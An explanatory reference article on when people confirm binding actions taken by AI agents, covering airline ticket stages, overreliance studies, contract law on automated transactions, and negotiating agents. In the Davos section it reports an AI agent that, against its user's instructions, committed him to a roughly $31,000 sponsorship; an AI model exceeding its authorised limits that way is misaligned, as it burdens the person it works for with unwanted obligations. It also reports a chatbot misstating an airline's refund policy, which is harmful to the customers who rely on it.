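# Human confirmation of binding actions in AI-assisted transactions

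## What makes an action binding, and what confirmation is meant to do

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks for someone by using websites, software or messages. Human confirmation is a safeguard that requires the agent to stop and ask a person for approval before it takes a binding action. An action is binding if it creates a legal or financial commitment or is expensive or difficult to undo, like accepting an offer, placing an order or releasing a payment. The agent can do non-binding work alone, such as searching for flights, comparing them, asking for quotes, proposing meeting times and filling a shopping cart, because these steps commit nobody.

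Many developers let their agents take non-binding steps freely but require a person to approve binding ones. Whether this works depends on which steps are treated as binding and how often the person asked to approve them notices that something is wrong. Buying a plane ticket is a convenient first example because US airlines and their regulator have written down what each stage of the purchase obliges the buyer to do.

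### A $400 flight, from search to refund

Suppose a traveller asks an agent for a flight three weeks from now, and the agent finds one for $400. Searching and comparing don't commit her to anything. The $400 should be the full amount she would pay, because airlines and travel agencies must show a total that includes taxes and mandatory surcharges, according to the US Department of Transportation's consumer guide *Buying a Ticket*. Sellers can add extras such as seat selection or onboard Wi-Fi only if the buyer takes an affirmative action, such as ticking a box, and they may not tick the box in advance. Therefore, even before it reaches the payment button, an agent that fills in the booking form is making choices that count as the buyer's consent to extra charges.

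The agent might next hold the fare. According to American Airlines' *Hold your reservation*, a customer can hold a trip on select flights at least seven days away for 24 hours without paying, and the hold lapses automatically if nobody completes the booking. A hold still has some consequences. The airline allows one per destination and timeframe and cancels duplicates, and its contract with the passenger, *Conditions of Carriage* (2026), prohibits holding reservations to block seats or obtain lower fares. An agent that placed ten holds to keep its options open would conflict with both rules.

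Other holds cost money. United Airlines' *FareLock* holds a seat at a set price for 3, 7 or 14 days. The travel blog Flight Wisdom's *United FareLock in 2026* (2026) puts the fee at $5.99 and up, and says it is neither refunded nor credited towards the ticket. The traveller therefore spends money before buying a flight.

The next steps, order and payment, are separate operations, though most shoppers experience them as one click. A software registry run by IATA, the airlines' trade association, lists creating an order without payment and creating one with instant payment as two different capabilities. A traveller on American's website is bound by the purchase, because the contract's terms, including a waiver of class actions, apply "when you buy a ticket". The purchase also binds the airline, which may not raise the price afterwards except for a government tax or fee that the buyer agreed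 to in advance.

Customers can reverse some flight bookings for a short time. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer Service Plan* requires airlines either to hold a fare without payment or to allow cancellation without penalty for at least 24 hours when the customer books a week or more before departure. American offers both. CBS News' *American Airlines makes its flight refund policy more restrictive* reported that American's 24-hour refund covered flights as little as two days away until late July 2026, and that the minimum is now seven days. After the first day, customers who cancel still get their money back for a refundable ticket and get travel credit for a non-refundable one.

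The federal rule does not cover tickets bought through online travel agencies or other third parties. An agent that buys the same $400 fare from an online agency may therefore leave its user without the right to undo the purchase, even though choosing a website looks like part of the comparison stage.

| Step | Does it commit the buyer? | Does money move? | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and comparison | No | No | None needed |
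| Free 24-hour hold | No | No | Lapses by itself |
| Paid hold | Only to the fee | Yes, from $5.99 | None for the fee |
| Order without payment | Depends on the seller's terms | No | Depends on the seller's terms |
| Payment and ticket | Yes | Yes, $400 | Full refund for 24 hours, if bought from the airline a week or more ahead |
| Cancellation | Gives up the seat and the fare | Back to the buyer, or as credit | Rebooking at the current price |

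Cancelling a booking is a binding action because the seat may be gone or cost more an hour later. An agent that cancels and rebooks to catch a price drop may also breach American Airlines' contract, which prohibits "automated re-shopping" by the passenger or the passenger's agent. The airline defines this as robotic rebooking of the same trip to get a lower fare where no change fee applies, and it reserves the right to cancel the ticket and refuse a refund.

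### Commitment, money and reversal

In the ticket purchase, three things happen at nearly the same moment: the buyer becomes legally bound, money leaves her account, and the purchase becomes harder to reverse. In other transactions, these happen separately often enough that a rule based on only one of them will sometimes give the wrong result.

A refundable ticket is a contract, and $400 moves, but the buyer can reverse the whole thing at no cost until she travels. The FareLock fee is small and gone for good, and leaves her free not to fly. A hotel booking with a cancellation charge and payment on arrival commits the guest while no money moves at all. And an email to a landlord that mentions the highest rent the tenant would accept costs nothing and creates no contract, but nobody can make the landlord forget it. An agent whose only rule was to ask before spending would send that email without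 a pause. (Whether an email can also conclude a contract is a matter of contract law, which looks at what the parties' words and conduct signify.)

This is why the definition of a binding action includes steps that are merely costly to undo. Some software designers don't consider legal status when they classify actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that classifies actions by reversibility and by how much damage a mistake would do. Fixed rules block the dangerous actions and allow the low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. This works well for buying a plane ticket, but it would work less well for signing a one-year lease unless whoever writes the rules counts a legal obligation as damage.

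### Approval before, at and after the moment

A person can control a binding action at different times. Confirmation is approval of one specific binding action just before it happens, such as a traveller approving a particular flight on a particular date for $400. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls this runtime approval and finds that it is the only type of control in its survey that pauses the agent and leaves the decision to a human. Most of the fifteen systems it covers request approval for single commands or calls. The simplest let the person allow or deny the action, while others let the person edit it first, so the traveller could correct the date and then approve.

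Advance authorisation is approval given beforehand for any action within stated limits. Examples include "Book it if the fare drops below $400" and United's auto-pay option, where the customer agrees while buying FareLock that the airline will charge her card for the ticket when the hold ends, without asking her again. Some payment systems put such permissions into a mandate, a digitally signed record of what a person has authorised an agent to buy or pay. The difficulty with advance authorisation is that the person giving it has to foresee what could go wrong, and a $400 limit, for example, doesn't rule out a flight that lands at the wrong airport.

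In review afterwards, the agent acts and the person then checks the result. This is useless for the email to the landlord, but the 24-hour refund makes it workable for a ticket bought well ahead, as long as the traveller opens the receipt the same day.

### The jobs people give to confirmation

The most obvious purpose of confirmation is to catch errors. If the agent has picked the wrong month, the traveller can notice and refuse. She can do this only if the screen shows the relevant facts and she is attentive enough to compare them with what she wanted.

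Confirmation also serves as proof of consent, and for that purpose the buyer's attention hardly matters. Under the transport rules, a ticked box allows the airline to charge for extra legroom whether or not the buyer read the label. A related purpose is to settle who bears the loss when a purchase turns out badly, since a developer or merchant can point to the approval and say that the customer agreed. Banks also use confirmation to stop fraud, so the approval has to show that the person giving it is the account holder, for instance through a code sent to her phone.

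One prompt may do some of these jobs well and others not at all. For example, a tired traveller might use her own fingerprint to approve a flight in the wrong month. The fraud check has worked, her consent is on record, and she may well have to bear the loss, but the prompt has not caught the error. A company that mainly wants protection from complaints could be content with such a prompt. Its users have reason to want errors caught, and catching errors is the job for which good evidence is hardest to get.

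### Why people approve what they should refuse

Overreliance is the general term for accepting an AI system's output or proposed action when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Somebody can distrust an agent and still approve its mistake because she is in a hurry. The paper also describes underreliance, in which people reject sound advice or avoid a useful system, and traces both failures to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called them misuse and disuse.

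One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. A person buying the plane ticket might approve the wrong date because the agent proposed it, or never ask about refunds because the agent's summary left them out. Approval fatigue is a different problem, a decline in attention after many approval requests. Because most of the requests are harmless, people get used to approving them without reading.

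In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people three tasks, including trip planning, and a chatbot whose answers contained planted, plausible errors. They then checked how far the errors carried over into the participants' final answers. Participants who relied too much on the chatbot tended to skip the initial reading and copy whole blocks of text. Some hesitated over a wrong answer, asked a follow-up question, and then accepted the answer anyway, so a user who has doubts at an approval screen may still approve. The researchers set the time limits so that people would need the chatbot's help, which probably produced more reliance than an unhurried holiday booking would. The study also doesn't establish which of the behaviours associated with overreliance cause it.

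Measuring how well people approve actions takes two numbers, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every error but also blocks every sound action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports both an unsafe approval rate, the share of actions that should be refused but that people approve, and a legitimate approval rate, the share of sound actions that people approve. The ideal rates are 0% and 100%, respectively. A third measure, confirmation recall, is the share of actions needing confirmation for which the agent stops and asks. If an agent asks in 80% of such cases and the person catches half of the errors she is shown, confirmation stops only about 40% of the errors.

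### When is it worth asking?

The following test is this reference's own, a deliberately simple one. Ask for confirmation when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·V

Here p is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, d is the share of wrong actions the person catches, and L is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. The left side is the average loss that asking for confirmation prevents. On the right, c is the cost of the person's time for one review, f is the share of sound actions the person refuses, and V is the value lost by each such refusal. Subtracting the unsafe approval rate from 1 gives d, and subtracting the legitimate approval rate from 1 gives f.

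An example with invented numbers shows when confirmation is worth its cost. Suppose an AI assistant proposes 1,000 purchases, 20 of them wrong, and the person reviewing them catches half of the errors. Each review takes 20 cents' worth of her time, for a total of $200. She also wrongly refuses 5% of the 980 sound purchases, or 49, at $10 each, which adds $490. Stopping 10 errors therefore costs $690, so confirmation saves money when an error costs more than $69. By that measure, it is worth asking her to confirm a nonrefundable $400 ticket but not a $15 phone charger.

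The refund window lowers L, the average loss from a wrong booking. If the traveller would spot 85% of wrong bookings on her receipt in time for a full refund, the average loss from a wrong $400 booking falls to $60, and on these numbers the agent may as well buy first and let her check later. For a flight in five days, however, American now gives credit instead of a refund on most tickets. If a $400 credit is worth $250 to her, even an error she notices at once costs her $150, so the agent should ask before buying.

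The test covers only whether a confirmation catches errors, so a bank or a court may have good reasons to want a confirmation that fails it. The test also treats each request in isolation, but every extra prompt may make the person a little less attentive to the next one, and c does not include this effect.

That last omission is serious because the threshold depends heavily on d. With the other numbers unchanged, if the person catches 90% of errors, asking is worthwhile for losses above about $38. If they catch 10%, the threshold is $345. Below roughly 9%, asking isn't worthwhile even when the full $400 ticket is at stake, and at zero it never is, however large the loss. A developer can estimate p from test runs or refund requests. But d depends on the person, the screen and how many prompts came before, and the only way to learn it is to show people wrong actions and count how many they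 catch. Hossain and colleagues did this, and their reviewers caught between 45% and 76% of unsafe requests, depending on the screen. However, half of all the requests in that study were unsafe, and people who expect trouble that often probably look harder than someone buying a plane ticket.

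## How contract law marks the moment of commitment

A contract forms when one party makes an offer and the other accepts it, and courts judge both acts mainly by what they would mean to a reasonable person on the other side. An airline that receives a complete order and a valid card number can normally take the order at face value, so the contract does not usually depend on whether the traveller noticed a wrong date on the approval screen. Legislators have had to decide whether the airline can still rely on the order when the buyer's software placed it and she never saw it.

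### Contracts that nobody reviewed

In the United States, the main text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which a national commission on state laws completed in 1999 for states to enact individually. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 covers automated transactions, in which no person reviews the dealings on at least one side. Two "electronic agents" can form a contract for their users "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the programs' actions or the resulting terms. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, for instance, keeps this wording. A contract can also form when a person deals with a program, if the person freely takes an action that they have reason to know will complete the deal. The usual example is clicking the last button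 in a checkout.

The drafters had stock control in mind. Their official comment describes a car maker's computer that sends an order when inventory data fall within set parameters, and a supplier's computer that confirms the order and ships the parts. The drafters regarded the program as a tool and held that the intention to contract comes from programming and using it. They also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and devise their own instructions, and they left the courts to interpret the definition to cover such programs.

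A reorder point carries out a decision that somebody made in advance, but an instruction like "Find my sister a nice present" hardly does. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithmic agent do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. That argument is hard to make under Section 14, because a contract can form without anyone knowing the terms, and the shop sees an ordinary order however vague the instruction was. Scholz's argument is stronger if the user asked the agent only to compare presents and it bought one, because she can then say that she never used the tool for buying.

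Section 14 removes only one objection to a contract, the lack of human review. The ordinary rules on consent still apply, and American courts enforce them strictly against websites. In *Godun v. Justanswer LLC*, a federal appeals court held in 2025 that customers had not agreed to a website's terms merely by signing up or continuing to use it. The site had to give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the customer had to do something that unambiguously showed assent. It isn't obvious how this test, applied there to human customers, carries over to software, which can easily read pale grey text that a hurried shopper might miss. A merchant would want the court to consider what the program read, and the shopper would argue for what she could have seen herself.

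### When an American buyer may undo an error

Section 10(2) of the same Act lets a buyer who is an individual, not a company, avoid the effect of an error she made in dealing with the seller's electronic agent, provided that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. When she learns of the error, she must promptly tell the seller about it and say that she did not intend to be bound. She must take reasonable steps to return what she received, or destroy it if the seller tells her to. She must also not have used it or benefited from it. This last condition will often rule out purchases of information, because the drafters counted mere access to information as a benefit. Sellers cannot exclude the section by contract.

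Section 10(2) was written for the shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a site that accepts the order at once. The drafters wanted to give merchants a reason to build in safeguards, and they named the confirmation screen as one. A merchant that shows such a screen has given the shopper an opportunity to catch the error, so section 10(2) no longer applies, even if the shopper doesn't read the screen.

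Suppose the traveller wanted to fly on 12 May but her own agent ordered a ticket for 12 June. Her first difficulty is that the error must be one "made by the individual". The official comment limits this to human error and leaves errors by an electronic agent to other rules. She could reply that the same drafters count an electronic agent's actions as those of the person using it, so the error was legally hers. That is a fair reading of the words but probably not what the drafters meant.

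The answer may also vary by state. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* has the uniform wording. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 719.270* omits "by the individual", so an error "made in dealing with" the seller's system seems to be enough, whoever or whatever made it. A buyer in Nevada therefore has a better argument than one in Arizona. The Vermont Statutes' *Effect of change or error* (2019) adds errors "on the part of the individual", which might cover a mistake by the buyer's tool.

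Even in Nevada, the review page is a problem for her. Airline websites generally show the itinerary before payment, and her agent continued past it without stopping. She can argue that an opportunity to correct an error counts only if it reaches a person. But the airline provided the page and she chose to send software to it, so the airline probably has the better case. The section would help her most if her agent ordered through a programming interface with no review step.

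An approval screen in her own agent doesn't help her either. If she approves 12 June without reading the screen, she has now made an error herself, but in dealing with her own agent, and the section covers only errors made in dealing with someone else's.

That leaves the general law of mistake. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a widely used summary of American contract rules, a mistake by one party releases her only if she did not bear the risk of it and either enforcing the contract would be unconscionable or the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. An airline would have no reason to suspect a mistake in an ordinary ticket for June, but it would be in a weaker position if it accepted an order for 400 seats in one passenger's name without question. For ordinary errors, the 24-hour refund is far more useful to her than contract law.

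### The European order button

Article 11 of the European Union's 2000 E-Commerce Directive requires online sellers to give customers effective and accessible means of identifying and correcting input errors before they place an order, and to acknowledge the order without undue delay. Businesses can agree to waive these requirements when dealing with each other, but not when selling to consumers. The duty to provide means of correction does not apply to contracts concluded entirely by email, including those made by an AI agent.

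Under Article 8(2) of the 2011 Consumer Rights Directive, a trader must clearly and prominently show a consumer the main features of the product, the total price and any minimum duration directly before she places an order that obliges her to pay. She must then explicitly acknowledge that obligation. If she orders by pressing a button, its label may contain only the words "order with obligation to pay" or an equally unambiguous phrase. If the trader gets this wrong, the consumer is not bound. The directive exempts passenger transport from most of its rules but not from this one, so the rule covers plane tickets.

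The Court of Justice of the European Union has read the provision strictly. In *Fuhrmann-2* (C-249/21, 2022), a guest reserved four double rooms at a German hotel through Booking.com by clicking a button that read "complete booking". He never turned up, and the hotel charged him €2,240 in cancellation fees. The court held that only the words on the button count, even if the rest of the booking process made clear that the guest would have to pay. It left the German court to decide whether people necessarily and systematically associate "booking" with an obligation to pay. If they also use the word for free reservations, the label is ambiguous and the guest owes nothing.

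In *Conny* (C-400/22), decided in 2024, a tenant had used a website to hire a company that recovers excess rent from landlords. The fee was a third of the yearly saving, owed only if the company succeeded. His landlords argued that he had never validly hired the company, because the order button did not mention payment. The court held that the button rule applies even when the obligation to pay depends on a further condition, because a warning given after the condition is met comes too late for the consumer to refuse. The court added that the consumer may choose to keep a contract that does not bind him, which makes the rule less useful to third parties such as the landlords.

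European buyers can also withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, and since June 2026 EU law has required traders to offer an online function for doing so. Flights and hotel rooms for fixed dates are exempt. An agent can therefore order a kettle with little confirmation, since its user faces little legal risk beyond perhaps the cost of returning it, but booking a holiday the same way would be a mistake.

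### When software clicks

Neither ruling involved software acting for the buyer. Suppose a shop labels its button correctly and the consumer's AI agent clicks it. On the simplest analysis, the shop has done everything the directive requires, and the click counts as the consumer's acknowledgment because the agent is her tool, so the contract binds her. But she never saw the label, which is meant to make a person pause.

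Under *Fuhrmann-2*, whether a button is properly labelled depends on what its words mean to an average consumer. An agent may have read the whole page and correctly worked out that "complete booking" would cost its user €2,240, but that doesn't help the hotel. Oddly, the user gets no benefit from a good label but can still get out of the contract if the label is bad. A hotel might reply that someone who sends a program to read the page doesn't need the protection, but the directive contains no such exception.

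Some agents send an order directly to the shop's computer, without pressing a button. The rule on button labels then no longer applies, but the shop must still obtain the consumer's explicit acknowledgment. The natural place to obtain it is the approval screen in the agent's app, since the consumer sees no other screen. On this reading, "Looks good" alone would be a poor label on that screen, and a shop that relied on the agent's developer to collect the acknowledgment would be taking a risk with every order.

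Advance authorisation is harder still, because a user who tells her agent to buy a ticket if the fare drops below €400 may do nothing more before she owes the money. *Conny* was about an order placed with a trader, not an instruction to one's own software, but its reasoning fits. Her last chance to refuse is when she gives the instruction, so she needs to learn then that it can oblige her to pay. A signed mandate would help to prove what she agreed to.

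Lawyers have begun to review these rules. Slides published by the University of Reading (2023) proposed that EU consumer law would be ready for automated decisions if it could deal adequately with consumers who use digital assistants. In the same year, *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)*, an interim report from the independent European Law Institute, applied a similar test to the main directives and recommended clarifications and additions. Twigg-Flesner, one of the project's leaders, has since suggested in *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law* that a more basic assumption should be re-examined, namely that consumers know less than traders. An agent that reads every term and compares fifty sellers does weaken that assumption, but the buyer benefits only if the agent acts on what it has read or tells her.

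### Whose act it is

Both American and European analyses rest on the idea that an agent's act counts as its user's act. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law states this idea in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, which has legal force only in countries that enact it. Like section 14 of the American Act, the Model Law prevents anyone from treating a contract as invalid solely because no natural person reviewed it.

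Under Article 7 of the Model Law, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the acts of automated systems, that procedure governs. Otherwise, an act is attributed to the person who uses the system "for that purpose". The guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the law lists factors that may help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person need not have known what the system was doing, and an unexpected result is not in itself a reason to deny that the act was theirs. According to the guide, Article 7 identifies the person behind an act, while other law determines what that person owes. Any claim they have against the company that supplied the agent also falls outside the Model Law.

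Article 8 covers unexpected automated acts. It is optional because some of those involved in the drafting thought existing law was sufficient. Under the article, the other party may not rely on an automated act if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or ought to have known that the user did not expect it. The parties can agree to different terms.

The second condition decides most cases. The airline has no way of knowing that the traveller wanted May, so Article 8 does not release her from the June ticket, even if her agent behaved bizarrely. The article would help her with the 400 seats, however. It also protects sellers. If an airline's pricing system offers a $400 seat for $4, a buyer who ought to realise that the airline did not expect this cannot enforce the price. Agents that search for the lowest fare will presumably find more such errors than people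 do, so sellers may use the article more often than buyers.

What a party "knew" is harder to establish when software acted on both sides. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at roughly 250 times the market rate. The majority looked to the knowledge of the software's programmer, found that he had not known of any mistake, and refused to undo the trades on that ground. His code was deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same output. A person who types a request into an AI agent writes no such rules, so a court has much less to examine. UNCITRAL considered a provision that would have allowed a system's design and the circumstances of its use to serve as evidence of state of mind, but left the matter to judges.

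### Confirmation or objection

The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* (2025), also a proposal, covers the design of assistants, the contracts they make and the supplier's liability to third parties. It deals directly with the user's chance to intervene. Article 6 would require suppliers to build in either a confirmation model or an objection model, or to let consumers opt out entirely, according to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025).

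The two models differ in what happens when the consumer does nothing. The assistant waits under the confirmation model, so no contract forms, but goes ahead under the objection model. Suppose an assistant announces on Friday evening that it will buy a €400 ticket at noon on Saturday, and its user sleeps through the morning. She will have bought the ticket under the objection model. If she had to confirm first, she would miss the €400 fare if the price rose in the meantime. Objection therefore seems better suited to purchases she can return and to repeat orders that are nearly always right, while a flight with no right of withdrawal should need her explicit confirmation.

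Article 22 limits attribution by letting the consumer reject an act of the assistant that deviates from reasonable expectations, for instance because of a malfunction. In the institute's summary, this limit depends on how the assistant behaved, and there is no mention of what the trader could have known. If that is the whole rule, the traveller with the June ticket has a real chance under Article 22 but almost none under the UN text. Somebody then has to bear the loss, and at the European Law Institute's webinar, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University worried about fairness to traders who deal with unpredictable assistants. She also thought some of the liability rules might burden suppliers so heavily that they discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, also warned that some provisions may go too far.

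Tang's concern about traders has some weight. A small hotel cannot inspect a guest's software, and it may have turned other guests away. The assistant's supplier is better placed, since it can test the product, add an approval step and spread the cost of rare failures over all its customers. That is a good argument for making the supplier pay, but a weaker one when the user gave a careless instruction.

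Businesses may not have to wait for legislation, because Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted clauses that firms could put into their own contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* is a working draft that the European Law Institute has not approved. It offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". The first compares the agent's act with the limits in the contract between the two firms, the second with what the parties could reasonably expect, and the third with the settings that the user gave the system.

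Whether an agent's order counts as unexpected can depend on which standard the parties choose. Suppose a framework contract allows orders of up to 500 chairs, the buyer sets its agent's limit at 100, and the agent orders 300. The order is expected under the contract's limits but unexpected under the buyer's settings. Whether 300 chairs is reasonable to expect depends on the buyer's past orders. A supplier would be unlikely to want a clause based on the buyer's settings, because it cannot see them. Another clause would stop either firm from challenging a contract solely because no authorised person supervised the system.

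The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, a project running until March 2027, extends this work to consumer contracts. In *EU Commission eyes expert group for model terms in AI-powered contracts*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the European Commission was considering an expert group to draft model terms, and that many of those consulted preferred such soft measures and urged caution about new hard rules.

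### When the seller's software misinforms the buyer

Attribution can also make a business liable for what its chatbot tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which excluded claims made after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

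The decision does not bind other courts, and it rests on negligent misrepresentation rather than contract formation. The tribunal found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable because it saw no reason why he should have had to check one part of the website against another. A tribunal might decide differently if a buyer's agent had read both pages. The airline could argue that the pages the agent read contained the contradiction, and that the buyer is responsible for what her agent read.

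### The AI Act's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the provision people most readily associate with human approval, would not apply to most shopping agents. It covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes systems used to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, but not those used to book flights or order groceries. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias. An agent that only applies for a loan on its user's behalf would not normally be high-risk, but the bank's system that scores the application would be.

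The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, whether an agent asks its user before buying depends mostly on the developer, and on payment law where a bank has to check who is paying. This will remain true for ordinary purchases after those dates.

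## Agents that negotiate and arrange: from inquiry to commitment

In January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny San Francisco technology company, asked an AI agent to arrange a speech for him at the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of business leaders and policymakers in Davos. Overnight, the agent looked up people connected with the event, texted them and had a long conversation with a businessman in Switzerland. It got Heyneman a speaking slot but also agreed, against his instructions, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship, according to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* puts the price at $30,000.

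When Heyneman told the organisers he could not pay, they threatened to bar him from the event, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. Neither report mentions a checkout or a card number. The agent seems to have incurred the bill only by sending messages.

### Which message made the commitment

Neither report quotes the conversation, but its likely course is easy to reconstruct. The agent did not commit Heyneman to anything by searching for contacts, texting them, asking for a slot or asking what one would cost. The commitment came with the agent's first message promising money. If the businessman named a price, that message was the agent's acceptance. If the agent itself proposed a sponsorship, the proposal was the decisive message, because the businessman could then close the deal by accepting while Heyneman slept. The agent therefore needs confirmation before it sends an offer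 as well as before it accepts one.

The Times article doesn't specify which instructions the agent broke. Andrew Lee, whose company built the agent, Tasklet, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. This explanation is convenient for his company, but it is plausible. "Get me a speaking slot" and "don't spend much" are compatible until someone quotes a high price, and then the agent can obey only one of them. A user writing a prompt at bedtime may not foresee the conflict, but the agent is in the conversation when it arises, and that is a good moment to stop and ask the user.

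Lee's advice in the Times article is to let an agent draft any number of emails but not send any without checking with the user. That rule would have saved Heyneman the 24,000 francs. It would also have held back every harmless first inquiry, so he would have woken up to drafts and no replies. If the agent had been free to inquire but had to stop before promising money, he would have had a price that he could refuse.

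The narrower rule depends on telling the two kinds of message apart. "Wonderful, count us in" contains no figure, but as a reply to a quoted price it accepts that price. A filter that searches outgoing messages for amounts of money would miss it, so the check must also consider the other side's last proposal. If the agent does the checking itself, a misreading that makes it overspend may also keep it from asking for confirmation.

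### Kasbah's two messages

An early system avoided this difficulty by limiting the messages agents could exchange. *Kasbah* (Chavez and Maes, 1996) described a website built at the MIT Media Lab where people created software agents to buy and sell goods for them. A seller entered the price she wanted, the lowest price she would take and a deadline. Her agent started at the first price and dropped towards the second as the deadline approached, along a curve she chose. Buying agents worked the same way in reverse.

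In one of the paper's examples, a selling agent asks 100 for an ace of spades and will go down to 50 over just under four minutes. A buying agent offers 70 and will go up to 110 over just under five minutes. Each changes its price at a constant rate, so the prices meet after about 83 seconds, at roughly 82.

Owners could choose to approve a deal before it became final, and could ask for an email when the agents reached a tentative agreement. Chavez and Maes evidently expected some people to want to make the final decision themselves. But waiting for approval can delay a deal that the agents reached quickly. If the owner reads the email an hour later, the seller has either turned other buyers away for an hour or sold the card to one of them.

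*A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, describes a six-hour trial of a revised version with about 200 people in October 1996. This time the agents closed the deals themselves and notified their owners afterwards by pager. The stakes were low, since people traded mugs, chocolates and similar goods for play money, and the organisers completed the exchange from their own stock if one party failed to turn up. Even so, early tests had suggested that people were uncomfortable delegating to an agent whose behaviour was complex and hard to predict, so the researchers made the agents simpler.

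The agents in the trial could make only two requests. One asked for the other agent's current price and committed neither agent. The other, "I offer X. Will you accept?", bound both agents if the answer was yes. The protocol had no way to send pleasantries, so an agent could not agree to a deal by accident while being friendly. An agent that writes ordinary English lacks this protection. A developer could restore some of it by making the agent send offers and acceptances through a separate function that requires approval, but the agent could still accept something by accident in an ordinary text message.

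### Walmart's limits

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because a human buyer's time would have cost more than it gained. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022) describes how Walmart gave this work to a chatbot from Pactum. The chatbot asked suppliers for early-payment discounts or more time to pay. In return, it could offer 30, 60 or 90 days' notice of termination instead of none, and sometimes the prospect of more business.

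The first trial began in Canada in January 2021 and lasted three months. Walmart invited about 100 suppliers of goods for its own use, such as carts and fleet services, and 89 took part. The chatbot reached agreement with about 57 of the 89 (64%), against a target of 20%. Negotiations took 11 days on average, and Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending involved. After Walmart extended the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa, the chatbot closed deals with 68% of the suppliers it approached, with average savings of 3%. A person who ran the project at Walmart co-wrote the article, so these are the company's own figures.

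People made most of their decisions before any negotiation started. Buyers chose the suppliers and worked out the scenarios, managers decided which concessions could be exchanged for which, and lawyers checked the chatbot's script and the resulting contract. The chatbot therefore had advance authorisation within tight limits. *Capture savings*, a Pactum sales page, also describes a form of confirmation for exceptions, in which anything outside the limits goes to the customer's staff.

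The Harvard Business Review article does not say who signed the agreements for Walmart, or whether a buyer read each one first. Chain Store Age, a trade magazine, reported that once a negotiation is complete, the details go automatically into Walmart's business systems. That suggests agreements are recorded quickly, but a manager could still sign each one.

The limits work well here because the chatbot negotiates over a handful of known terms with suppliers that Walmart has already approved. If it concedes 30 days' notice where none was needed, it does little harm. Heyneman's agent had an open-ended task, and he would have had to think of sponsorships to forbid them. A spending cap of zero would have ruled them out even if he hadn't thought of them, provided the agent counted a promise to pay as spending. Researchers at MIT also describe companies moving this kind of software from low-value,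 repetitive negotiations to key procurement decisions, where even a mistake within the limits can be expensive.

### Project Deal, with nobody asked

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents made deals for 69 of the company's employees without anyone approving the deals first. Each employee spent less than ten minutes telling Claude, Anthropic's AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Claude agents then traded for them in a week-long market in December 2025 and could not consult them while bargaining. The agents struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the employees later met to exchange the goods. In a footnote, Anthropic says it does not think agents should be deployed this way in the real world.

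Asking people to confirm each deal would not have been much of a burden. Every deal has two sides, so full confirmation would have taken 372 approvals, or between five and six per person. One of those requests would have gone to the employee whose agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned, and he would almost certainly have noticed the duplication. But the errors cost little, because the average deal was worth about $22 and each agent had only $100 to spend.

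Approval would probably have done less to prevent bad prices. Anthropic ran three more versions of the market for study only, and in two of them it randomly assigned some participants a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is the midpoint. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the weaker one's results.

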